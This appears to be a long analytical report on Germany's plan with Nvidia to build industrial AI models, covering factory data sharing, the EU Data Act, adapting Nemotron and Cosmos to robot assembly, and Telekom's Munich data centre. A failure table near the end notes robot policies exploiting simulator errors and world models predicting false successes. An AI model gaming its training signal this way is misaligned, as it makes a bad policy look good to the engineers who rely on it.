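A model for German factories has to learn from factory data, and companies hold almost all of it. On stage with Huang, Merz appealed to the Mittelstand: "Please open your doors for AI to make use of your data," as Stanciuc quoted him. He described this data as already available. The data exists, but many firms would need months of work before a developer could train anything on it, and some have good reasons not to share it.

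### Why politicians want this data

Mario Draghi made the most detailed case for data as Europe's strength in AI in a Financial Times article in September 2026, which Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Draghi* summarises. He concedes that European AI labs cannot match American and Chinese ones financially and that Europe is far behind in making the most advanced chips, but he considers data the one area where Europe can still be sovereign and the asset with the most potential for growth. European authorities hold decades of health records and statistics, and Europe's highly automated factories produce large amounts of machine-readable data. He argues that Europe must keep control of how this data is stored and processed, because companies that cannot keep their data in Europe may decide against using AI.

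He cites a European Central Bank projection that fast AI adoption would add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which has been almost zero since 2022, according to 冯 (2026), in *不足5%！欧洲AI算力全球占比悬殊，德拉吉呼吁欧洲大规模建设AI数据中心*.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has since made much the same argument. She told the European Parliament in September that Europe did not have to develop the breakthrough technology itself to get the most value from it. B.T.'s *Von der Leyen vil bruge industridata til at få Europa frem* (2026) reports that she pointed to European industry's high-quality data in November, and that the Commission expects to present its first AI proposal for a particular sector in December. Two Danish professors disagreed about her plan. Thomas Bolander, who researches AI, thought it dangerous for Europe not to control the whole supply chain.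 Mikkel Flyverbom, who studies digital change, was relieved because he expected Europe to lose a very expensive race anyway. heise's *Hightech Agenda* reported that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, called using industrial data the most obvious approach.

Draghi's argument is stronger when applied to the United States than to China, whose factories are also highly automated. His article cites a Commission estimate that Europe's data economy will exceed €800 billion by 2030, but that figure covers all sectors and is little guide to the value of factory data. The strongest point in his favour is that American AI developers cannot collect factory data from the internet, as they did with text. German developers can't either, so the advantage depends on companies agreeing to share their data.

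Merz said the day after the signing that German industry had gathered valuable data and that "we" were determined to use it ourselves, according to AFP's *Merz preist Industriedaten als "enormen Vorteil" für KI-Aufbau in Deutschland an* (2026). Huang said that Germany's manufacturing data and expertise "belongs to the nation", the Associated Press reported. Under German law, however, nobody owns data as such. Companies control their data through passwords, contracts and the protection of trade secrets, so neither Merz nor Huang can offer it on their behalf.

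### What the data can teach a model

Five kinds of manufacturing data matter most for industrial AI.

| Data | What a model can learn from it | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings, such as vibration, temperature and motor current | How a healthy machine behaves and what changes before it fails | Many factories keep only averages, which hide short spikes |
| Machine programs, the code that steers a milling machine or robot | Which sequence of movements produces a given part | The code omits what the operator adjusted by hand |
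| Design files | The shape, material and permitted deviations of a part | They show the part as planned, not as made |
| Inspection images | How a good part differs from a defective one | Defects are rare, so most images show good parts |
| Fault records | Which cause lay behind a symptom and which repair worked | Technicians write notes like "cleaned, runs again" |

Manufacturing data is more useful when different types are combined. A model trained only on inspection images can learn to spot a scratch. If the developer can also match each image to the machine program and sensor readings from the same minute, the model may learn what caused the scratch.

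The most useful data for training robots often doesn't exist yet. Recordings of a robot repeating a programmed movement add almost nothing after the first few hundred cycles. A robot arm that has to correct its grip on a crooked component needs recordings of many different grips, including failed ones, and few factories have had a reason to make them. Merz's remark about data already available in companies therefore fits maintenance and quality control much better than physical AI.

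### From the machine to the training set

Companies first have to find their data. A machine's control unit may read a sensor thousands of times a second and overwrite each value moments later. Other data sits in the production planning system, the quality lab or a maintenance technician's spreadsheet. Older machines may have no network connection. Storing every reading is rarely practical, since a vibration sensor that takes 20,000 readings a second, at two bytes each, produces about 3.5 gigabytes a day. A company therefore has to decide in advance which readings to keep.

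Cleaning and labelling usually take the most skilled work. Engineers have to align clocks, convert units and match names for the same measurement, such as "T_4" on one machine and "oil temp" on another. Someone who knows the machine then has to mark what each example shows. Rare faults make this slow. A line that scraps one part in a thousand must make 500,000 parts before it has 500 images of defects, and those may be spread over ten kinds of defect.

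The company also has to settle who may use the data. A supplier may have sent its design files under a confidentiality agreement, and a customer may own the machine that produced the readings. A log that shows which employee ran a machine is personal data. If the company has a works council, it needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff. Removing names and shift times partly addresses the privacy problem, but shift times can explain why a machine behaved differently at night.

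Finally, the company delivers the training data in an agreed format, with a description of how it was produced. This step is hard to reverse because the recipient can delete the files later but cannot reliably remove everything a finished model has learned from them without retraining the model.

### Four ways to share

The simplest method is a *common pool*. Each company copies its data to a central store, and one team cleans it and trains a model on all of it. The team can spot broken sensors and conflicting labels, so this method usually produces the best model. But the companies have to pay for a secure store and an operator they all trust, and one break-in can expose everybody's data. Machine data can also reveal how much each company produces, and competitors who exchange such information risk breaking competition law.

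In *federated training*, the data stays on site and only model updates travel. A coordinator sends every company the same model, each company trains it for a while on its own data and sends back the changed parameters, and the coordinator averages them and starts again. In the standard method, which McMahan and colleagues at Google published in 2017, the new model is

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} w_k$$

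where $w_k$ stands for the parameters from company $k$, $n_k$ for its number of examples and $n$ for the total. A company with 8,000 examples therefore counts four times as much as one with 2,000, and the shared model may end up fitting the larger company's machines better.

Federated training suits companies that would never let raw data leave their sites, but every participant needs its own computing hardware and someone to run it. For a model with two billion parameters stored at two bytes each, each participant also has to send and receive about four gigabytes per round. Nobody can check the full dataset for errors. The updates can also reveal the training data. In 2019, Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed training images from the updates a model produced while learning from them. Encryption can hide individual updates from the coordinator, and added noise makes reconstruction harder but tends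 to make the model less accurate.

A *data space* is a set of common rules and software that let companies exchange data directly, without a central store. BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and many of their suppliers built Catena-X for the car industry. A supplier lists a data set in a catalogue and attaches conditions, for example that the buyer may use it only to calculate a car's carbon footprint. If the buyer accepts, the supplier's software sends the data straight to the buyer's. Manufacturing-X is a government-backed programme to build data spaces for other industries, including mechanical engineering. Plattform Industrie 4.0, the network through which the ministries want to recruit smaller firms, helped to launch Manufacturing-X and so already has experience with data spaces.

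Data spaces work well for establishing who is asking for data and on what terms. But each firm has to install and maintain the software, which is a burden for a supplier with no IT department. A small firm also gains little until its customers have joined. Once a buyer has the data, the terms are much harder to enforce technically. If the buyer copies the data for another purpose, the supplier has to rely mainly on a contract. Catena-X first focused on tasks such as tracing parts through the supply chain, which need much less data than training a large model.

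*Synthetic data* comes from a simulation or a generative model instead of a real machine. A developer can take the design file of a gearbox, simulate a cracked tooth in a thousand positions and get correct labels automatically. This helps with rare or dangerous faults, and no customer has to reveal anything. The expense is in building an accurate simulation. If the simulation is wrong about friction or lighting, a model can do well on synthetic examples and fail in the factory. A simulation also cannot include a fault whose cause nobody understands. Synthetic data therefore reduces the need for company data, but developers still need some real data to check the results.

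No method suits all five kinds of data. A pool is probably best for fault records, because technicians' notes are of little use without a common vocabulary. Federated training makes more sense for continuous sensor readings, which are bulky and reveal more about production. The ministries have not announced which method the models planned with Nvidia would use, and companies can hardly judge a request for their data until they do.

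### Why companies hold back

Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Deal mit Nvidia* reported just before the summit that many small and medium-sized firms lag in digitalisation partly because they fear losing control of their data. The fear is well founded, because a specialist's advantage may be the temperature curve it uses to harden steel, which its sensors record every day. German law protects a trade secret only if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that hands over such data without strict confidentiality terms could lose both the secret and its legal protection.

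Recent experience of theft also makes managers cautious about sharing data. In a 2025 Bitkom survey, 87% of companies reported data theft, espionage or sabotage in the previous twelve months. The survey covered stolen devices as well as hacked networks, and it did not measure how many companies would refuse to share data. A survey of manufacturers' willingness to give production data to a shared AI model would be more useful here.

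Even with better security, companies with the best data may not want to pool it with competitors. Suppose ten pump makers pool their records of bearing failures. The market leader has 1,000 cases and the other nine have 100 each, so the pool holds 1,900. The leader gets access to nearly twice as many cases as it had before, while each rival gets 19 times as many. Because the leader gains least relative to its competitors, it has reason to stay out, which would cut the pool by more than half. The organisers could pay companies for their data or give large contributors better terms, but they would need a way to value the data before anyone has trained a model on it.

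Huang himself warned Germany against giving away knowledge and value abroad, according to Schwarzwälder Bote. A machine builder could be doing that if a foreign company used its data to build a model and then sold the model back to it. Storing the data in Germany would not settle who may use the finished model or who earns money from it.

### What the EU Data Act requires

The Data Act, an EU regulation that has applied since 12 September 2025, covers data from connected products, such as cars, smartwatches and factory machines that can transmit their readings. A company that holds such data must give the product's user access to it, as HLC's *EU Digital Omnibus and Data Act* explains. The user is whoever owns, rents or leases the product. Access is free, and the user can also ask the holder to pass the data to another company, such as an independent repair firm. That company may not use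 the data to develop a competing product. Machines that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must also give users direct access to the data where this is relevant and technically feasible.

The Act limits machine builders too. They may use non-personal data from a customer's machine only under a contract with that customer, and may pass it to third parties only to fulfil that contract. Machine builders with fewer than 50 employees and at most €10 million in annual turnover or total assets are generally exempt from these rules, unless they belong to a larger group.

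The Act does not require companies to give data to an AI project because a ministry supports it. Authorities can demand data only in narrow cases of exceptional need, such as a public emergency, and training industrial models does not qualify. Design files are also mostly outside these rules, because engineers create them rather than machines generating them through use. The parties have to settle the rest by contract, including the price of the data and who gets the model. The Act does stop companies from imposing certain unfair data terms on other companies, which helps small firms that deal with large ones.

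When Bitkom surveyed companies in the first half of 2025, only 1% had fully implemented the Act and about half believed it did not apply to them. Some of those companies were probably wrong, since the Act also gives rights to every company that uses a connected machine.

Lawmakers are revising the Data Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The main dispute over the Act concerns Article 4(8), which lets a data holder refuse access in exceptional cases if it can show that disclosing a trade secret would very probably cause it serious economic damage. Germany, France and several other countries want stronger protection for secrets, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. In a June statement published by SPCR (2026), a Czech industry association, business groups went further and called for trade secrets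 to be excluded from the Act altogether, arguing that proving harm case by case is uncertain and burdensome. The Czech government, however, warned in comments to the Council of the EU that broad exemptions would undermine the Act's main principles. A draft opinion in the European Parliament (2026) also treats refusal as a last resort, after technical and contractual safeguards.

The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, two days after the signing in Berlin (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Their position would also make it easier to train AI on personal data, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Germany voted against it, partly because it wanted an impact assessment first. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the member states, so companies deciding before then should plan with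 the current rules.

A blanket exclusion for trade secrets would protect know-how, but a manufacturer could label ordinary machine data a secret to keep its customers dependent on its own repair service. This would also hurt industrial AI, because customers would then need the manufacturer's consent to use data from their own machines in AI projects.

### A machine builder's decision

A hypothetical firm in Baden-Württemberg with 80 employees builds machines for sealing food trays. Its 120 customers own 300 of these machines, all connected to the firm's remote maintenance service. Each machine has about two faults a year, so the firm receives about 600 fault reports. Only 15 of them concern worn gearbox bearings, too few to build a reliable warning system. A research institute proposes that the firm pool its data with nine similar manufacturers. Together, the ten firms would record about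 150 bearing failures a year.

The firm is too large for the Data Act's exemption. Its service contracts let it use the data for maintenance and to improve its own machines, but not share the data with a pool, so it has to ask every customer for permission. If customers with a third of the machines agree, and the other manufacturers get the same share, the pool will receive data on about 50 bearing failures a year. That is far fewer than 150, but more than three times as many as the firm sees alone.

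Getting customers' permission takes more time than preparing the data. Labelling the 200 fault reports from participating machines takes 100 hours at half an hour each, while talking to 120 customers for three hours each takes 360 hours. A trade association could shorten these conversations by drafting a standard clause that all ten manufacturers use.

The firm should also separate its data by how much it reveals. Vibration readings from the minutes before a bearing failed give away little, because the firm buys its bearings from the same suppliers as its competitors. Sealing temperatures and speeds reveal more of the firm's own know-how, and a dairy customer could worry that they show how many yoghurts it packs per hour. Staying out of the pool would not keep all this data from others, because any customer can ask the firm to send data from the customer's machine to an independent repair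 company.

On these numbers, the firm should offer the bearing data and withhold the sealing data. It should insist on a contract that bars the institute from sharing the raw data with anyone, including Nvidia, and that gives the firm the right to run the finished model on its customers' machines. Without that right, it would spend 460 hours improving a product that another company could then sell to it.

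## Building industrial models from Nemotron and Cosmos

Nemotron and Cosmos, the two possible starting points, are not ready for a production line. Nvidia's technical papers suggest that adapting them takes far less training than building industrial models from scratch. The papers contain much less evidence on tasks that depend on touch, which make up much of assembly work.

A robot arm might, for example, have to push a steel pin 10 millimetres thick into a hole in a gearbox housing that is 0.05 millimetres wider than the pin. The arm has to find the hole, line the pin up and react if the pin jams.

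### How Cosmos predicts a scene

A world model predicts what happens next in an environment, often in response to a given action. For the pin, it would take the current camera picture and a planned movement of the gripper, and produce a video of the likely result. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a technical report Nvidia published in June, describes models in three sizes: Edge with 4 billion parameters, Nano with 16 billion and Super with 64 billion. Each combines a network that interprets text and images with one that generates video, sound and movements.

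Raw video is too bulky to process directly, so an encoder first compresses it into tokens. Each token is a short list of numbers that represents a 32-by-32-pixel patch of the picture over four frames. The encoder reduces five seconds of video at 832 by 480 pixels, about 48 million pixels in total, to about 12,000 tokens. A decoder later turns tokens back into pictures.

If the picture shows an area 40 centimetres wide, one pixel covers about half a millimetre and one token about 15 millimetres. The gap between pin and hole is a tenth of a pixel, so a camera at that distance can't show whether the pin fits.

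Movements become tokens too. An action token records how far the gripper has moved and turned since the previous frame, and how far open it is. This format leaves out motor commands, so robots of different makes can share one model, with a small input and output layer for each type of robot.

To train the generating network, Nvidia's developers add random noise to recorded video and have the network work out how to remove it. The objective is to make this error as small as possible:

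$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\big\| v_\theta(x_\sigma, \sigma, c) - (\epsilon - x_0) \big\|^2\,\right], \qquad x_\sigma = (1-\sigma)\,x_0 + \sigma\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the tokens of the real video, $\epsilon$ is random noise of the same size, and $\sigma$ is the noise level, from 0 (the clean video) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the mixture $x_\sigma$ and the context $c$, which contains everything that stays clean, such as the first picture, the written instruction and the actions. Its output $v_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the network's parameters, is a prediction of $\epsilon - x_0$, the direction from the video to the noise. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over videos, noise samples and noise levels, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss.

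To predict the pin's next few seconds, the model starts with pure noise in place of the future frames and removes it in 50 steps. The developers train the same network for other tasks by changing which tokens are noisy. If they put noise on the actions and keep the video clean, the network learns to infer which movement caused a recorded change. Putting noise on both teaches it to choose a movement and predict the result together, which makes it a robot policy, the part of a control system that picks actions.

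The June version generates a whole clip at once, so it is no use to a robot that chooses each movement after seeing the result of the last one. In the November paper *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026), Nvidia's researchers retrained Nano to generate eight frames at a time, using only earlier frames and the actions for that interval. They cut the noise removal to four steps and trained the model to continue from its own output, because small mistakes otherwise accumulate. The retrained model ran at 48 frames a second on a single Nvidia GB300 processor, faster than the 30 needed for live playback.

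They then gave the model one picture and 30 seconds of recorded robot movements, and compared its video with the real one. On 232 clips of two-armed AgiBot robots, the average score corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 19% of the full brightness range, compared with 24% for the strongest rival tested. In the June report, Cosmos3-Super had an error of about 5% when it predicted just 16 frames for a different robot. The comparison is rough because the tests differ in more than length, but a developer should still trust the first second of such a video far more than the thirtieth. The researchers also note that contact mechanics, task success and the behaviour of a policy inside the simulator need separate evaluation, and these are what matter for the pin.

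### What Nemotron contributes

Nemotron could turn a work instruction into a sequence of steps, search old fault reports for similar jams, or draft a change to the machine program for an engineer to check. It would not steer a robot arm.

Two design choices reduce the computation and memory the models need for their size. Most of the parameters sit in small sub-networks called experts, and the model uses only a few of them at a time. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a router that picks 6 of 128 experts for each token, alongside two that always run. Ordinary language models also rely on attention layers, which compare each new token with all earlier ones and need more memory as the text grows. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes replacing all but a few of these with Mamba-2 layers, which carry forward a summary of fixed size. This suits long inputs such as several months of maintenance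 logs.

| Model | Published | Parameters | Used per token | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 31.6 billion | 3.2 billion | Text |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550 billion | 55 billion | Text |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | October 2026 | 30 billion | 3 billion | Text |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | October 2026 | 120 billion | 12 billion | Text, images, video |

At four bits per parameter, Lightning takes up about 15 gigabytes, small enough for a single workstation card. A Mittelstand firm could run it on its own premises and keep its fault reports there.

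Nvidia trained the largest model on 20 trillion tokens of text, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). It chose the first 15 trillion for variety and the last 5 trillion for quality. Filtered and synthetic web text made up about half of the first part and 38% of the second. The rest included computer code, mathematics, academic and legal texts, and material in 11 languages, including German. The report doesn't list manufacturing as a category. Nvidia then trained each of the October models on a trillion tokens to match the predictions of the next-larger Nemotron 3 model, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

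### Adapting them to the pin

Cosmos3-Nano is the sensible size of base model for the arm, since Super is four times as large and the June release did not include Edge. Nvidia also published a version of Nano that already works as a policy, trained on 350 hours of recordings from a Franka arm, a common laboratory robot. It takes three camera views and the arm's current position, and returns the next 32 joint positions at 15 a second.

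Each decision covers two seconds of movement. If the pin catches on the rim just after the arm has started, the arm could keep pushing until the next decision. Cosmos also has no input for force. The engineer would therefore be better off using the model to carry the pin to the hole and a conventional force controller, which can react hundreds of times a second, for the last few millimetres.

Any base model the partners choose will soon be out of date. Nvidia announced Cosmos 3.5 two days after the signing in Berlin, according to *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, which Briski (2026) wrote for the company. Hintze reports in *KI-Agenten auf Speed* that Nvidia plans to release Nemotron 4 Super in early 2027. A project's recordings and tests should outlast any one model, so they deserve more care than the first adapted model.

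Nvidia's work on Indian languages could serve as a template for continuing Nemotron's training. The developers trained Super on another 100 billion tokens, a tenth of them in Indian languages and the rest from the previous mixture. Scores on five tests in those languages rose by 5 to 10 percentage points, and they saw no losses in English. In an earlier experiment with legal texts, a Nano model's average score on legal tasks rose from 64.6 to 74.7.

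A German project would struggle to copy this with factory text. Ten billion tokens is about 50 million fault reports of 200 tokens each, and the packaging-machine maker in the earlier example receives 600 a year. Nvidia used machine translation to make up for the shortage of Indian-language text, but translation can't supply details of repairs that nobody recorded.

Industrial developers will more likely use a smaller set of carefully checked examples. In November Nvidia released a chemistry dataset and training recipes for adapting Nemotron 3.5 Super in this way. The biotech company Lila Sciences used its adapted version to design recipes for quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Nemotron for Science* (2026), which relied on Nvidia's press release, reports that this version reached 61% accuracy and beat OpenAI's far more expensive GPT-6 Astra. The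 Jülich research centre is also building on the model, so at least one German institute is already learning to adapt it.

For Cosmos, the firm needs video of pin insertions, including failed attempts, with the matching gripper movements. Nvidia's own action data would help less than its volume suggests, because two-thirds of the 61,300 hours show human hands filmed from a head-mounted camera, and only 35 hours come from the arms of Universal Robots, a make that many smaller factories use. The hand videos do have some value for robots. When Nvidia trained a model on them first and on AgiBot recordings afterwards, it made better predictions for the robot at every stage than a model trained without the hand videos. The firm could film its own workers inserting pins, if the works council agrees.

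**Training a policy in simulation.** A physics simulator such as Nvidia's Isaac Lab can run thousands of copies of the workstation in parallel. The policy begins with nearly random movements. The software gives it points when the pin goes deeper and deducts points for high force, and over many attempts the policy learns which movements score well, a process called reinforcement learning. The engineer varies friction, lighting, the position of the housing and the exact width of the pin between attempts, so that the policy can't depend on a single setting.

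One of the November Cosmos models turns a simulator's depth map or outlines into realistic video, while the simulator still calculates which objects touch. For insertion, this seems a better use of Cosmos than letting it predict the contact, because the simulator, not a video model, determines whether a steel pin fits.

**Testing on the machine.** The first runs should use a low force limit and a scrap housing. The firm then needs many more attempts to estimate how often the arm fails. If the arm succeeds 300 times in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. On a line that inserts 1,000 pins a day, that would mean ten stoppages a day. To show with the same confidence that the arm fails less than once in a thousand attempts, the firm needs about 3,000 flawless insertions, which would take about 17 hours at 20 seconds each.

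### What recent experiments found

The closest match to the pin is *SRSA* (2025), in which Guo, Tang and colleagues trained robot policies entirely in simulation to fit parts together. For each new part, they searched their collection for a policy likely to suit it and trained that policy further. On a real arm, the policies succeeded in 90% of attempts on average. That is impressive for research but far too low for a factory, where it would mean 100 failures in every 1,000 pins.

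Luo, Xu and colleagues did better in the same year by skipping simulation. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a person watched a real robot practise and corrected its mistakes. After one to two and a half hours of training per task, the robot succeeded nearly every time at tasks such as pushing memory modules into a circuit board. Robots that had only imitated demonstrations succeeded about half as often. The firm could probably train its arm this way in an afternoon, but it would have to repeat the training for every new task and take a machine out of use each time.

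For *SplatSim* (2025), Qureshi, Garg and colleagues trained some robot policies on recordings of a real arm and others only in a simulation with photorealistic views, then tested both on the real arm in simple tabletop tasks. The policies trained on real recordings succeeded in 97.5% of attempts and the simulation-trained ones in 86.25%, which means that failures rose from one in 40 attempts to about one in seven.

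Combining simulated and real data usually helps. Maddukuri and colleagues reported in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) that adding simulated data to real demonstrations improved performance on real robots by an average of 38%. In a study of a robot pushing objects across a table, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that the benefit was greatest when real data was scarce and levelled off as they added more simulated data. Their results also suggest that for tasks involving contact, correct physics may matter more than visual realism, which is mainly what Cosmos improves.

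Generated video can also teach a robot movements for which it has no recordings. Jang, Ye and colleagues at Nvidia and several universities tested this in *DreamGen* (2025). They trained a video model on recordings of a humanoid robot, GR1, picking things up and putting them down. They then had the model generate clips of the robot doing other things, such as pouring and hammering, and inferred the movements that would have produced each clip. In a familiar room, a policy trained on this data succeeded in 43% of attempts at new actions, compared with 11% without the generated clips. In unfamiliar rooms, the success rate rose from 0% to 28.5%. These gains are large but start from a low base, and pouring tolerates far more error than a 0.05-millimetre gap. Nvidia has since published a Cosmos variant for the same robot, listed in *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI*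 (2025).

As a policy, Cosmos 3 compares well with its rivals but poorly with factory requirements. On RoboLab, a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks with ten attempts each, the adapted Nano succeeded in 39.7% of attempts when given specific instructions. The next-best model from another developer, π0.5 from the US company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 28.1%. On LIBERO-10, a simpler simulated test, Nano reached 97.4% after 2,000 rounds of additional training.

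Nvidia also entered the policy in RoboArena, where volunteers run two policies on a real robot without knowing which is which, and say which did better. The policy ranked first at the end of May 2026 with a rating of 1870, ahead of a rival at 1785. But its rating was based on 20 comparisons and had an uncertainty of 122 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The ranking also doesn't show how often a policy will succeed at a task such as inserting a pin into a hole.

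### How these models fail

Many failures remain hidden in an average success rate, and engineers need separate tests to find them.

| Failure | With the pin | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong contact physics | Real friction is higher than simulated and the pin jams | The force rises while the pin stops moving; simulated runs show no such pattern |
| Exploited simulator error | The policy relies on a movement that works only in the software | Success drops in a second simulator with different physics |
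| Changed appearance | An oily housing or a new lamp hides the hole | Success drops when testers change only the lighting or surface |
| Drift | The generated pin slowly changes length or vanishes | The error against recorded video grows with every second |
| Invented success | The video shows the pin sliding in although the gripper missed | Testers enter a deliberately wrong movement and the video still shows success |
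| Forgetting | The model handles pins well but has lost older skills | Scores fall on tests it passed before the new training |
| Sensitivity to wording | "Fit the pin" fails where a precise instruction works | Success varies between phrasings of the same task |

For anyone who uses a world model to judge a policy, the most dangerous error is a predicted success where the robot would fail, because it makes a bad policy look good. The written descriptions of training clips can cause this error. If a clip is described as "the arm places the pin in the hole", the model can learn to draw the outcome from the text and ignore the movement. Nvidia's researchers dealt with this in November by rewriting the descriptions of most robot clips to cover only the starting situation.

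Nvidia's own developers encountered forgetting when they trained Nemotron 3.5 Super on long software projects. Afterwards, the model scored 33.5 on a test with inputs of a million tokens, and another 9 billion tokens of training raised the score to 81.0. The developers noticed the problem because they ran the test again, and a firm that checks its adapted model only on pins would miss a similar loss.

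Cosmos's score on RoboLab fell from 39.7% to 20.6% when the instructions were vague. On a production line the wording can be set in advance, so this matters mainly for robots that take spoken orders from staff.

### What "open" covers

Anyone can download the parameters of Cosmos3-Nano and Cosmos3-Super, three specialised versions and the code. Nvidia released them under OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive Linux Foundation licence that lets companies use, change and sell the models as long as they pass on the licence text and notices. Nvidia released earlier Cosmos and Nemotron models under its own licence, which ended a user's rights if they removed a safety guardrail without a suitable replacement. Because terms can change between versions, developers have to check the licence of the exact model they download.

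The training data is only partly open. For Cosmos, Nvidia published five synthetic datasets, including one of warehouses, but not the 348 million video clips used in the first stage of training. The human-hand recordings are proprietary, and the driving data comes from Nvidia's own cars. Together they make up 84% of the action data by hours, so outsiders can adapt Cosmos but could not reproduce it. Nemotron is more open, because Nvidia publishes large parts of its training data along with the recipes.

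A permissive licence does not require developers to publish what they build. If the ministries want open industrial models, they have to make publication a condition of funding. That would give firms with the best data another reason to withhold it, since competitors anywhere could download the finished model. One compromise would be to publish a general model for a whole industry and let each firm keep the version it trains on its own processes.

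### Other places to start

In March 2025, Siemens announced an Industrial Foundation Model meant to work with 3D models, technical drawings and other engineering data. Neither Nemotron nor Cosmos was built primarily for such data. Several German machine builders, including Trumpf and Grob, agreed that summer to pool anonymised machine data with Siemens. The Siemens model is probably the better base for designing the gearbox housing or programming the machine that drills the hole, but it seems less suited to steering the arm. Siemens is developing it for its own products, and a firm that uses it through Siemens software could not take the parameters elsewhere.

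The French company Mistral and the German SOOFI project also offer open language models. Nvidia reports that the base version of Nemotron 3 Ultra is clearly more accurate than Mistral Large 3. SOOFI S is much smaller, but German researchers built it and can explain every step of its training. A state-funded project may value that more than a few extra points on a benchmark.

Nvidia built Cosmos3-Nano and Super on Qwen3-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and took the video encoder from Alibaba's Wan2.2. A German team could also start from these two models, but it would have to do without Nvidia's video and action training. In Nvidia's experiments, leaving out only the action data lowered Nano's success rate on RoboLab from 39.7% to 30.2%. On LIBERO-10, the version without that data was still at 0% after 500 rounds, when the other had reached 25%, but after 2,000 rounds the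 gap was only two points. This head start matters less the more good data a firm has for its own task.

Physical Intelligence has published the parameters of π0.5, a model made for robots. Meta's V-JEPA 2 predicts a compressed description of the scene instead of generating an image. In 2025 Meta trained a version with only 62 hours of robot video, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new surroundings in 65% to 80% of attempts. Nvidia has a separate family of policies called GR00T, and version N1.7 is available for commercial licensing, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Expands Physical AI Ecosystem with New Models and Industrial Partnerships*. Its predecessor, N1.6, scored only 5.3% on RoboLab.

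Training everything from scratch makes little sense for this project. Nvidia trained Nano's generating network on 31 trillion tokens, using 1,024 of its GB200 processors, before it added any robot movements, even though it was building on Alibaba's models. A German consortium starting from scratch would spend most of its computing budget teaching a network basic physics, such as how objects fall and doors swing. The exception is a small model for a narrow job, such as predicting bearing failures from vibration, where general knowledge of text and video adds little.

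If the firm makes one gearbox all year and the pin never changes, a force controller and a small policy trained for that part will also be cheaper and more reliable than anything derived from Cosmos. A large model becomes worthwhile when the arm has to handle 40 different housings in batches of 50, as it might at many Mittelstand manufacturers, and an engineer can't spend days on each.

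## Computing power and who pays for it

Deutsche Telekom built and runs a privately funded data centre in Munich where the industrial models could be trained. Nobody has publicly committed to paying for the training. The hundreds of millions of euros that Handelsblatt reported before the signing would be far more than Germany needs to adapt Nvidia's existing models, and probably enough to train new ones from scratch.

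### The Industrial AI Cloud

Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia announced the Industrial AI Cloud, a data centre service for industry, in June 2025. Langkamp wrote in *AI Turbo for Gigafactories* that Nvidia would supply 10,000 GPUs and Telekom would handle the building, operations, sales and security. By November the partners put the cost at €1 billion. Schindera called the cloud a "purely private-sector initiative" in *For a sovereign Germany*.

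The site is an old underground data centre of the bank HypoVereinsbank in Munich's Tucherpark, next to the Eisbach stream, whose water cools the computers. Deutsche Telekom and the data centre company Polarise gutted and refitted it in about six months. Telekom reported that robots from Agile Robots, one of the four startups Nvidia plans to invest in, helped lay 75 kilometres of fibre-optic cable.

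Kühn reported in *Germany's first AI factory for industry officially goes into operation in Munich* that the centre opened in February 2026 with nearly 10,000 GPUs. But heise online's *Telekom data center to boost German AI performance by half* described four computer rooms that were still far from complete.

The 10,000 GPUs are of two very different types. A flyer from Telekom's IT subsidiary, T-Systems (2025), lists DGX B200 systems, each with eight large chips for training AI models, and servers with RTX PRO 6000 cards. The RTX cards are much cheaper and suit graphics, simulation and smaller models. Telekom's launch announcements give only the combined total, so the number of B200 chips could be well below 10,000.

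This mix of chips probably explains why reports of how full the centre is seem to conflict. Customers were using just over a third of it in February. In May, TelcoTitans' *DT mulls Munich AI Factory expansion as customers soak up capacity* reported that the Blackwell chips had sold out, yet in September *Deutsche Telekom-Aktie* (2026) put use at a little over 60%. Bernhard's *Ausverkauft* quotes Ferri Abolhassan, the head of T-Systems, as saying in November, "We are sold out." He added that customers mainly wanted the more powerful chips and that the other cards were harder to sell. The B200s therefore probably sold out first, and the RTX cards took until autumn. Customers can also reserve chips and leave them idle, so "sold out" is better evidence of Telekom's income than of how much computing German industry does.

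The users include Siemens, Daimler Truck, the chemical park operator Currenta and the robot software company Wandelbots. Abolhassan said Daimler Truck can now test new vehicle functions in less than a day instead of seven. Noxtua uses the centre to build AI for lawyers. The largest reservation made public is for SOOFI, the German open language model project. Deutsche Telekom (2025) set aside about 130 DGX B200 systems, or just over 1,000 GPUs, for it from March 2026.

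On 9 November 2026 Telekom announced that it would double the number of chips for just under €250 million. The new chips are B300s, the generation after the B200. The first stage cost four times as much, partly because Telekom had to refit the building. Even so, €250 million for 10,000 new chips would be only €25,000 each, which is low for a B300 with its server and network. Telekom may therefore be doubling only the number of the more powerful type. It did not say how many chips it had ordered or when they would arrive.

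The cloud is separate from the declaration of October 2026, which concerns models, not data centres. Telekom launched the cloud sixteen months earlier and is not a party to the declaration. It also built the cloud independently of the European Union's planned AI gigafactories, which would each have around 100,000 GPUs.

### The public money that Handelsblatt reported

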